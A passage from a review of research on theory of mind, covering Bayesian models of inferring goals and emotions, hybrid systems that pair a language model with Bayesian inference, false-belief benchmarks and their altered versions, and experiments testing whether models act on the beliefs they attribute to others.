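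Baker and colleagues suspect that people's inferences are often correct in simple cases such as walking to food, where humans may well plan efficiently. They add that people could also assume efficient planning in situations where others do not act rationally. A model that matched human observers perfectly would then make the same mistakes.

### Predicting how game-show players will feel

Inferring emotions takes a further step, because what someone feels depends on how events compare with what that person wanted and expected. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modelled the emotions that observers predict for players of "Split or Steal", the final round of the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two players talk, then secretly choose to split or steal the pot. They each get half if both split and nothing if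 both steal. If only one steals, that player takes the whole pot.

Their model has three parts. The first infers a player's preferences and beliefs from the choice to split or steal. Besides money, it allows for two kinds of dislike of unfairness, one of ending up with more than the other player and one of ending up with less. Take a pot of $100,000 and a player who is 70 per cent sure that the opponent will split. Let *m* be the weight this player puts on money, *g* the dislike of getting more and *l* the dislike of getting less. In thousands of dollars, and leaving out some refinements of the model, the two choices are worth:

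- Split: 35*m* − 30*l*
- Steal: 70*m* − 70*g*

A player who cared only about money would steal. So a player who splits probably has a high *g*, or a fairly low *m* and *l*, and observers drew the same conclusions from a decision to split. In the full model, the imagined player also cares about reputation and considers what an audience would infer from each choice, which puts one round of inverse planning inside another. A noisy-rational rule then converts the value of each choice into a probability, as in the corridor example.

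The second part of the model computes how the player would evaluate the result. Psychologists call these evaluations appraisals. If both players split, this player receives $50,000 after expecting $35,000 on average, a pleasant surprise of $15,000. The model also computes what the player would have received if the opponent had stolen (nothing) or if the player had stolen ($100,000). It makes similar comparisons for fairness and reputation.

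The third part translates 19 appraisal values into 20 emotions, including joy and contempt. Houlihan and colleagues estimated the definitions of these emotions from the predictions of 554 observers instead of writing them by hand. The observers saw a player's photograph, the size of the pot and both players' choices, and rated how strongly the player would feel each emotion.

The test used 1,512 other observers and 20 players with short descriptions, including an engineer and a councilman. Lin's concordance between the model's predictions and the observers' was 0.854, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation because it also falls when the predictions are consistently too high or too low. Agreement dropped to 0.762 when the researchers prevented the model from inferring anything about a player's mind from the player's choice, and to 0.663 when they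 limited it to money. The money-only version largely failed to predict social emotions such as guilt and envy.

It also failed to match observers' judgements of joy. For a given pot, observers expected about as much joy from a player who split and took half as from one who stole and took all of it. Players who steal may in fact enjoy their winnings less, or observers may just like to think so, in which case the full model has learned to reproduce their error. Houlihan and colleagues used hypothetical games for the test, and they say they measured only how similar the model's predictions were to observers' judgements and did not check either against what players felt.

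Earlier work used people's own reports of 6,000 real events. Given human ratings of 25 appraisals for each event, a simple classifier picked the reported emotion from 14 options 51 per cent of the time. This is far better than guessing, so appraisals carry information about feelings. But the figure cannot be compared with 0.854, which measures agreement with a different kind of judge on a much narrower range of events.

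### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching what targets do, even over a long period, would not be enough for researchers to avoid depending on human observers.

The corridor example shows why if the walker has β = −1, meaning he tends to choose the option he values less. If he wants the library, he steps towards the café with probability 0.88, as does a walker with β = 1 who wants the café. The two walkers have the same probabilities at every step, so an observer cannot tell them apart, however long he watches.

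Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this. They describe a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, plus a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are. An observer therefore can't determine the reward function from behaviour alone, even if they know what the person would do in every possible situation.

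The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the more surprising part of the paper argues that this fails too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
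- The person is perfectly rational and wants to perform exactly the actions observed.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions and is perfectly irrational.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour each consist of a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a sensible explanation has to contain more, because it must specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include, for instance, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Flipping the sign of both the rewards and the planner in any sensible explanation gives another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite. This result does not depend on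 the conjecture.

Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann say people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions", and argue that nobody could have learned them from behaviour alone. For example, the assumption that people seldom walk away from what they want is enough to rule out the reversed walker in the corridor. Inferring preferences is therefore still possible under the theorem, but part of the answer has to come from the observer's assumptions, and more data will not correct those assumptions if they are wrong.

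The noisy-rational rule, one such assumption, allows for random slips, which cancel out over time, but not for mistakes that repeat. If a smoker sincerely wants to quit but lights a cigarette every evening, an observer using the rule wrongly becomes surer each evening that the smoker prefers smoking. Researchers have built models that infer particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards, together with preferences. These models help if they include the bias the person has. Mistaken inferences matter in assistance games, designs in which a machine's goal is to satisfy the preferences it infers.

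Agreement with human observers is useful because a model that matches people's judgements about the food trucks has probably captured some of the assumptions they share, which could not be inferred from behaviour alone. But shared assumptions only narrow the options. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and even in one person before and after hearing a new argument.

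### Letting a language model supply the hypotheses

Someone had to list the trucks, the parking spots and the possible beliefs before the food-truck model could run, and few situations come with such a list. Recent hybrid systems use a language model to generate the list and Bayes' rule to weigh the possibilities on it.

Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced an early hybrid of this kind, BIP-ALM, in 2024. They tested it on MMToM-QA, their benchmark of questions about people's mental states that combine video with text. The researchers still had to specify by hand which mental states mattered and how they were connected. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automated that part as well. Their system works as follows:

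1. A language model reads the story and lists what happened at each step.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental states that might answer the question, starting with the last step only.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each state, and the system discards the improbable ones.
4. It estimates the individual probabilities, such as how likely an action is given a certain goal and belief. The system combines these with Bayes' rule.
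5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another mental state or an earlier step and tries again.

One test story asks whether Kavya, a florist, believes that the roses in her shop are fresh. She sees them fresh, a monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet. AutoToM's first model included only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed. It put the probability that she believes they are fresh at 0.50, which favors neither answer. The system then added her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet and starts making it from these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

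The scores below are percentages of correct answers. All the systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences come from the added procedures. MuMA-ToM involves several people interacting, and Hi-ToM has questions about beliefs about beliefs. The last column averages the three benchmarks shown with two others.

| System | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
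| GPT-4o alone | 44.0 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| SimToM (prompts the model to take a perspective) | 51.0 | 47.6 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| BIP-ALM | 76.7 | 33.9 | – | – |
| AutoToM | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 80.9 |
| AutoToM, mental states specified by hand | 79.8 | 84.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 |

BIP-ALM did slightly better than AutoToM on the benchmark BIP-ALM was designed for but very badly on MuMA-ToM, so the main benefit of building models automatically is flexibility. Bayesian inference seems to help most when the observer must interpret a long series of actions, as in MMToM-QA. For beliefs about beliefs, prompting GPT-4o to take a character's perspective worked nearly as well.

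Zhang and colleagues also removed components of the system one at a time. Without the step that discards improbable hypotheses, accuracy was similar but the system processed 53 per cent more text. Accuracy fell significantly when the system considered only the last step of a story. It also fell when the system considered every step, perhaps because irrelevant events interfered. The remaining errors came from irrelevant hypotheses, poor probability estimates when several hypotheses were similar, and missing mental states.

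In such a hybrid, the language model's probability estimates replace the noisy-rational rule. Because the model learned from text written by people, its estimates may include some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. They may equally include people's mistaken assumptions, which the benchmarks' answer keys would not necessarily reveal. AutoToM also stops searching once it is sufficiently certain, whether or not it is correct. Given the pacing walker and only two possible goals, it could stop after a step or two.

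*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to test a language model rather than to assist it. The researchers had GPT-4o predict actions from mental states and, separately, infer mental states from actions. They then used its predictions to calculate what its inferences should have been. In the corridor example, if the model predicts that someone who wants the café will step towards it 88 per cent of the time, and that someone who wants the library will do so 12 per cent of the time, it should put the probability of the café at 88 per cent after seeing that step. A more lenient test checked only whether the model would predict the original action from the mental state it had inferred. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o does not have a coherent theory of mind. Their method needs no answer key, but it measures consistency, and an observer can be consistently wrong.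 AutoToM is consistent by design because it calculates its inferences from its own predictions.

That calculation takes a lot of computing power, since the number of possible mental states may be unlimited and each one requires a prediction of what the target would do. *MindZero* (2026) therefore trains a language model that accepts images and text to output likely mental states and their probabilities directly. This should be faster, but it removes the intermediate steps that a person could inspect in AutoToM.

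*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) keeps the steps separate for a robot that builds something with a person. The two see the target construction from different viewpoints, so the robot has to infer the person's private goal. For each candidate goal, a language model predicts what the person would do, and a second call to the model compares the predictions with what the person did. The robot uses the resulting probabilities to plan its actions and decide what to say. Researchers can also compare the robot's guess with the person's actual goal, which was not possible with the food trucks.

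## Story tests of language models and altered versions that look for shortcuts

Most tests use a language model without the machinery that AutoToM adds. Researchers give the model a written story and ask what a character believes or will do. In 2023, tests of this kind started a debate about whether theory of mind had appeared in language models without anyone building it in, and researchers have been writing harder stories since then.

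### A complete test item

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 language models 40 false-belief tasks. Half follow the Sally-Anne story, and half follow the sweet-tube test, in which a container holds something unexpected. In one of the sweet-tube tasks, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label but doesn't look inside.

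The model continues the story from two prompts, and Kosinski reset it after each one so that it could not refer to its earlier answer. In the comprehension prompt, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, and the correct completion is "popcorn". In the belief prompt, she phones a friend to say what the bag she has found is full of, and the correct completion is "chocolate".

A model could produce "chocolate" without considering Sam, for example by repeating the label. Kosinski therefore added three control stories in which Sam's belief is true. The table shows, for each story, the right answer to the belief prompt, the answers two simple rules would give, and how often ChatGPT-4 (June 2023 version) was right in 1,000 attempts.

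| Story | Right answer | "Repeat the label" | "Name the contents" | ChatGPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief: Sam only reads the label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn (wrong) | 100% |
| Sam looks inside, then reads the label | Popcorn | Chocolate (wrong) | Popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label says "popcorn" | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam what is inside, and she believes it | Popcorn | Chocolate (wrong) | Popcorn | 99.6% |

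Kosinski also ran all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped, in case a model preferred one of the words. That makes eight stories with two prompts each, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 correctly. An average score would be misleading, because a model that always names what is in the bag, whatever Sam believes, would answer 14 of the 16 prompts correctly. A model that guesses between the two words would solve about one task in 65,000.

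The rule heavily penalises occasional errors. If errors are independent, a model that answers 98 per cent of prompts correctly will solve 72 per cent of the tasks, and one that answers 90 per cent correctly will solve only 19 per cent. ChatGPT-4 solved 75 per cent, while ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and an older model, davinci-003, each solved 20 per cent. The models' accuracy on individual prompts may have differed less than their task scores did.

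### Kosinski's claim and Ullman's alterations

The tasks in the original version of Kosinski's work, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), did not have these controls. Kosinski reported that the first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of the false-belief tasks, comparable with children of three and a half, and that the second solved 70 per cent, comparable with six-year-olds. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives davinci-003's score as 93 per cent, about the level of a nine-year-old.

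Kosinski suggested that the models might have acquired theory of mind as a by-product of learning to predict text. He expected scepticism, and added that machines which behave as if they have it would matter even to people who deny that the machines do.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made eight small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. One was the story of Sam and the popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 had answered both originals correctly. Each change made the original answer wrong, but GPT-3.5 kept giving it.

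| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
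| The cat sits *on* the containers, and John looks around | John thinks it is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | John thinks it is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks it is in the basket | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than they would in an average score. If a machine solves 100 problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small products, so nobody would call it 99 per cent able to multiply. GPT-3.5 may similarly have learned from many Sally-Anne stories that people look for things where they are not, which would explain its mistake about Mark.

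GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details irrelevant to the story. In the version with the transparent bag, Ullman tried a second belief prompt, which says that Sam is delighted with the bag and asks what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the right answer, by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman first reported the opposite result, then traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences.

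Some of the answers that Ullman counts as correct are open to dispute. The story with the phone call still includes the line that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which a reader might take to mean that John is unsure whether Mark went through with the plan. The line also doesn't fit well with the question about Mark, who knows that he moved the cat. The story with transparent containers is a clearer case, since GPT-3.5 still made the mistake when John looked carefully around the room.

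Kosinski says his critics helped him improve the method. Two of his control stories, in which Sam looks inside or her cousin tells her what is there, resemble Ullman's changes. On the stricter test, with the revised stories and the 16-prompt rule, davinci-003's score fell from 93 to 20 per cent. ChatGPT-4 scored 75 per cent, which matched six-year-olds in past studies, although those children had not taken Kosinski's tasks.

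After Kosinski's paper appeared in a journal, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, welcomed the controls but wanted researchers to test other explanations too, such as associative learning, in which certain cues become linked to certain answers. They recommended following researchers who study animals and children, who have built their case gradually through many experiments that each rule out another explanation.

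### Why the transparent container is difficult

In 2023, Natalie Shapira and colleagues turned Ullman's examples into a systematic test. Their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. With transparent containers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8 per cent of the time. Guessing between the contents and the label would give the right answer half the time, so the models must have been following a wrong rule.

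In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out which step of the reasoning was missing. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one hint at a time and asked about each of 14 such stories 20 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

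| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22 | 20 |
| The container is "see-through" | 19 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 19 | 20 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She also recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She also recognises what the label says | – | 27 |
| She also visualises what is inside | – | 56 |

The last two rows check whether the improvement could have had another cause. Any extra sentence puts more distance between the word "jam" and the answer, and a verb such as "recognises" draws attention to Anna's mind. Both helped a little, but far less than saying that she recognised the contents. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns but falls short of robust theory of mind.

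Keller and Eisenmann use these results to defend the models. They argue that many of the errors come from gaps in a model's knowledge of the physical world, since it has learned about transparent bags only from text, and do not show that it cannot represent beliefs. The table only partly supports this defence. If the difficulty were about transparency, the second and third wordings should have helped, but they made no difference. GPT-4 needed to be told that Anna knew what she was looking at. Psychologists count the step from seeing to knowing as part of theory of mind, and here the researchers supplied it. But once GPT-4 had that fact, it correctly concluded what Anna likes, which it could not have done by repeating the label.

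### Five tests and 1,907 people

Ullman assumed that his alterations would not matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, as part of a study with 1,907 human participants. In the main comparison, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B (a model from Meta) each took five tests in 15 separate chats, and about 50 people took each test. The tests covered false beliefs, irony, hints (such as remarking that a room is hot to get someone to open a window), "strange stories" about people who say things they do not literally mean, and faux pas. The table compares the models' results with those of people.

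| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same (near perfect) | Same | Same |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Much worse | Better |

The faux pas results depended on how the test was scored. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but it typically replied that the story does not make clear what Lisa knew. That reply is strictly true but is scored as wrong. Only two of the 349 replies from the GPT models stated that the speaker knew.

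Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, or it might generate several possibilities without ranking them. It could also infer the right answer but not commit to it, perhaps because developers train these models to be cautious. The researchers then asked GPT-4 whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. It answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation.

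The right answer to the key question is "no" in every faux pas story, so a model that always says the speaker didn't know gets full marks. LLaMA2 may have succeeded because it tended to give this answer whatever the story said. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. The original scores alone would have ranked the three models in almost the wrong order.

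The researchers also gave Ullman-style alterations to the GPT models and to 757 people. The models did badly, as before, but people failed half of the alterations too. A model's failure on those items is poor evidence that it lacks theory of mind, because people who have it also fail them. People and models still differed on the other half. The cause of the failures is unclear in both groups. Strachan and colleagues point out that a person or model may be sticking to a familiar script or may have overlooked that glass is transparent.

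### Memorised stories and memorised patterns

Four of the five tests came from published papers, which GPT-4 may have seen in training. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics have questioned the results of Strachan and colleagues because of this problem, known as contamination. But Strachan and colleagues had written new items for each published test, with the same logic and different content. If the models had been relying on memorized items, they should have done worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 did worse, and only on the faux pas test, where it had scored close to zero on the published items anyway. Kosinski also used new scenarios, written in August 2021 by a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis. The models' training data ended the following month.

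Rewording a story protects against memorised sentences but much less against memorised patterns. A model that has read thousands of stories about a moved object can learn that the answer is usually the object's first location, and this shortcut still works when the wording is new. Ullman's alterations test for this directly because they keep the familiar pattern but change the answer. Zhong and colleagues found spurious correlations in other theory-of-mind tasks, so the problem is not limited to famous stories.

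Ullman chose not to publish a large set of alterations. He worried that developers would train models on it, and that a high score would then be weak evidence of what the models had learned. He joked that his own paper was probably creating this problem for future researchers.

### Broader and harder benchmarks

Later researchers still published large benchmarks, but tried to make them harder to pass with a single trick. ToMBench, which Zhuang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, has eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, covering emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, beliefs and indirect speech. The team wrote the items from scratch to avoid contamination. Li and colleagues report that people scored 85.4 per cent and GPT-4 about 10 points lower. A model that has learned only what happens in Sally-Anne stories would do badly on most of ToMBench, but another model could have learned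 a different shortcut for each kind of task.

FANToM, a 2023 benchmark by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, tests models on conversations that some speakers leave and rejoin. For example, Ana leaves a group chat, and while she is away Ben tells the others that he has adopted a greyhound. After she returns, the model must answer several questions about the same piece of information: what Ana believes about Ben's dog, who in the group could say what breed it is, and whether Ana is one of them. The strictest score counts only conversations in which the model answers every question correctly. If a model answers that Ana doesn't know the breed but also that she believes Ben has a greyhound, it has contradicted itself and gets no credit. Models at the time did far worse than people on this measure.

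In late 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues introduced ExploreToM, a program that builds stories from basic actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret, and records what each character has seen and heard. It then searches for combinations of actions that a particular model gets wrong. Accuracy on the resulting stories was as low as 9 per cent for GPT-4o and zero for Llama-3.1-70B. The program searched for failures, so these figures are not estimates of how often the models misjudge ordinary stories. But the answer key is unusually reliable because it comes from the program's own records.

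ExploreToM also supports Ullman's worry about published sets. Training a model on the ExploreToM stories raised its accuracy on ToMi, an older false-belief benchmark, by 27 points. The model may have become better at tracking beliefs in general or better at a certain style of story, and we can't tell which from its score on a second benchmark of the same style.

### CogToM and the tasks that toddlers pass

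Newer models do well on most of the older tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 types of task adapted mostly from psychology, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in different orders, so that a preference for one position would not affect the results. Llama-2 models from 2023 scored between 45 and 55 per cent, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, scored above 80.

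The average accuracy across all models was between 90 and 100 per cent on many questions of the kinds used in earlier benchmarks. The kinds of task that CogToM introduced were much harder for the models, even though human annotators usually agreed on the answers. Models did worst on tasks about what another person can see from where they are, with a median accuracy of about 20 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

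Some models also did better on tasks that children master late than on tasks they master early. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5 per cent on questions about whether someone else might like a food you dislike, which toddlers understand, but 71 per cent on questions about people who hide their emotions. GPT-5.1 showed a milder version of this pattern. It scored 96 per cent on hidden emotions and 62 per cent on the "See-Know" task, which asks whether someone who has or hasn't seen something knows about it. GPT-4 missed the same step from seeing to knowing with Anna's transparent container.

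Tong and colleagues suggest that the models achieve a "simulated" theory of mind by learning patterns in language, whereas children's understanding grows out of perception. They may be right, but a different order of development does not by itself show that the later abilities are fake. People write much more about hidden feelings than about who can see which side of a box, so a model that learned real abilities from text could easily learn them in this order. The models were also told to answer without explanation or reasoning, which may have lowered their scores, probably more on puzzles about viewpoints than on questions about an embarrassed guest.

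### How good are the answer keys?

Deciding the correct answers for CogToM took a lot of judgement. GPT-5.1 drafted additional questions and answers for most of the tasks, and two trained annotators answered the questions independently. They agreed on 96 per cent of the standard moved-object questions, but on only 72 per cent of those about second-order false beliefs and 66 per cent of those about flattery. Another reviewer found faults in 28 per cent of the drafts for questions about people who rely on a single sense, like the blind men who each feel one part of an elephant.

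The team revised or discarded the faulty items, so the published benchmark should be better than these figures suggest. For flattery, though, two trained annotators often disagreed about the same story, and the final answer key reflects a decision between them. A model that gives the overruled annotator's answer loses a point, as GPT-4 did for answering that Lisa might have known about the curtains.

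GPT-5.1 also drafted the questions before taking the test, which could have given it an advantage. Reviewers rechecked a question only if an annotator disagreed with GPT-5.1 or reported a problem, so they would have missed any mistake shared by GPT-5.1 and both annotators. The annotators did correct GPT-5.1 fairly often. On one persuasion task, they always agreed with each other and rejected its answers to 17 per cent of the questions. Any remaining advantage cannot be very large, since Qwen3-235B did about as well.

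### CoMMET and the human baseline

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models and added pictures. Its 591 stories are based on a set of tasks that psychologists use with children, and questions interrupt each story. The models answer in their own words and often have to explain why a character did something. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks the answers, and a story counts as correct only if every answer in it is correct. The table gives the percentage of stories that each system got right. The first column covers stories that can be solved from the text alone, which the models read without pictures. The second covers stories that cannot be solved without the pictures.

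| | Text is enough | Picture needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.9 | 45.8 |
| People | 76.1 | 52.0 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 55.9 | 35.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 44.9 | 17.2 |

Five of the seven models scored above people on the text stories, but the human scores come from eight unpaid volunteers who answered 36 stories each. Some volunteers lost marks for carelessness or for replies that were too short. For example, a volunteer who was asked why a boy opened a yellow folder might say that he wanted to show his drawing, but leave out that the drawing was in the folder. This answer doesn't show that the volunteer misunderstood what the boy was thinking. Chen and colleagues treat the human scores as a reference point, not an upper limit.

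The models' mistakes are more informative than the ranking. In one story, Leo tells his mother he wants a red race car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a blue robot. The shop is noisy and she doesn't hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys him a robot instead and apologises that the toy he asked for was not available. Leo is surprised to find the robot when he opens the bag, because he assumed she had heard him and took her apology to mean that there were no robots.

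Models often explain Leo's surprise by saying he thought his mother didn't know he had changed his mind. This wrongly assumes that Leo knows what the reader knows. Even Claude Opus 4.7 got only 57 per cent of these stories completely right, and 29 per cent when the text came with illustrations. The volunteers got 25 per cent, though on very few attempts, so long chains of mistaken belief are evidently hard for people too, at least in this format.

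A mistake on one of the original children's tasks is harder to excuse. A girl asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. He should pack the medium cookie, since he thinks it is the biggest. Most models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered that he would pack the largest. When told that he packed the medium one and asked why, the models gave a sensible reason, that the large one might be too much for a snack, but did not account for what the father could see.

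### Whether the 2023 alterations still defeat current models

GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's altered stories, and the 2023 version of GPT-4 also failed the one with the transparent container. Whether current models still fail them has not been established. Neither CogToM nor CoMMET repeats his eight changes or includes a model released since mid-2026. The two benchmarks do show that models up to GPT-5.4 still make mistakes about what other people can see and what they learn from seeing it, which is the weakness that the transparent container exposed.

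If a current model passed all eight alterations, the result would be hard to interpret, because they have been public since 2023 and may be in its training data. Passing new alterations would be more convincing, especially ones that people reliably pass, but these would have to change the stories in ways the model's developers had not anticipated.

Kosinski argued that since the models of early 2023 seemed to pass the tests, either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists should reconsider what the tests measure in children. Ullman called this dilemma premature because his alterations had made GPT-3.5 fail, but he thought that later models might well pass both the classic tests and the altered ones. Even then, he replied, one could trust a test for children and distrust it for machines, because people judge minds partly by how a system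 produces its behaviour. For example, people don't thank a recorded message for wishing them a nice day. We know that a four-year-old has not read thousands of Sally-Anne stories, whereas a language model may have.

This reply is reasonable, because what a score implies depends on how else the test-taker could have reached it. But sceptics could use it to dismiss any result unless they say in advance which result would change their minds. If a model can tell what a character in a simple story believes, and passes new items, matched true-belief controls and unfamiliar alterations, few shortcuts could explain its success. Passing would show that the model can state such beliefs correctly, though not whether it would act on them.

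## Whether models act on the beliefs they attribute to others

People who realise that a colleague dislikes a plan usually take this into account when they next talk to her. Psychologists can therefore ask people what someone else believes and expect them to act on their answer. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers cannot expect the same of language models, and that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they test only the models' answers.

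Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal theory of mind*, which is correctly predicting or stating what another agent will do, believe or feel, from *functional theory of mind*, which is adapting one's own actions to suit that particular agent. Suppose your colleague writes "fine, do it your way" and an office program tells you that she still prefers her own plan. If the program is right, it has shown literal theory of mind. If it also drafts a reply that offers her a small trial, it may be showing functional theory of mind as well. Riemer and colleagues accept that the literal kind is enough for some uses, such as advising a person who then makes the decision.

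### Rock, paper, scissors against a predictable partner

Riemer and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. To measure the models' predictions separately from their choices, the researchers used one prompt to have them predict the partner's moves and another to have them choose their own.

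The measure of literal theory of mind is the percentage of correct predictions. The measure of functional theory of mind is *regret*, the reward a player loses compared with the best possible play against this partner:

regret = sum over all rounds of (reward from the best possible play − reward the player received)

If the partner always plays rock, the best play is paper every time, which earns 1 point a round. A player who picks evenly among the three moves averages 0, so its regret is 1 point a round. The researchers also calculated the regret each model would have had by always making the best reply to its own prediction.

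| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round if it had acted on its predictions | Points actually lost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| Simple table-based learner | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

The third column follows from the second. Suppose the partner plays rock. If the model wrongly predicts scissors, its best reply is rock, which draws and scores 1 point less than a win. If it wrongly predicts paper, its best reply is scissors, which loses and scores 2 points less than a win. A wrong prediction therefore lowers the score by about 1.5 points on average. Llama-2 70B predicted wrongly in 3.2 per cent of rounds, which gives an average loss of 0.048 points per round.

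The model lost 0.971 points a round. It predicted nearly all of its partner's moves but won only about 3 of a possible 100 points over the whole game, hardly better than choosing at random.

Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is the game's Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and some researchers think AI systems should aim for such strategies. Riemer and colleagues reply that it makes sense against the worst possible opponent, which most people are not. Against someone who has played rock fifty times in a row, it gives up almost every point a player could win.

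However, neither measure is much evidence that a player in this game attributes mental states to its partner. To predict "rock" after fifty rocks, a language model only has to continue a repetition, which its training on text prepared it to do. The table-based learner, which had the lowest regret, has no concept of a partner. It records how well each move has scored after each combination of moves in the previous round, and would do the same against an opponent without a mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by the problem it solves and do not require an explicit model of the other agent. Under the definition from the first section, which requires attributing mental states, low regret shows only that a player has adapted.

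### Telling the model what its partner will do

A language model that predicts its partner's moves well but plays badly may have no usable representation of its partner and may only be continuing the pattern of moves when asked for a prediction. Or it may have a usable representation but not use it when choosing a move. In the second case, giving the model the prediction before it chooses should improve its play.

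Riemer and colleagues included Mixtral's own prediction of the other player's move in the prompt for its next move. The predictions were right 92 per cent of the time. Mixtral would have lost 0.119 points a round if it had acted on them, but it lost 0.643.

They then gave Llama-3 70B, a stronger model, the partner's actual next move. With that information, a player who understands the game should win every round without inferring anything about the partner. Llama-3 still lost 0.238 points a round, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed getting the most points. The table-based learner did better without knowing the payoffs. Removing the payoff table from Llama-3's prompt reduced its loss slightly, to 0.103, but it needed the record of past rounds to play well. It seems to have relied more on that record than on working out which move beats which.

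Neither explanation fits these failures well. The model chose badly even when it had the correct prediction, so at least part of the difficulty was in working out how to act on it. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble reasoning over a long prompt.

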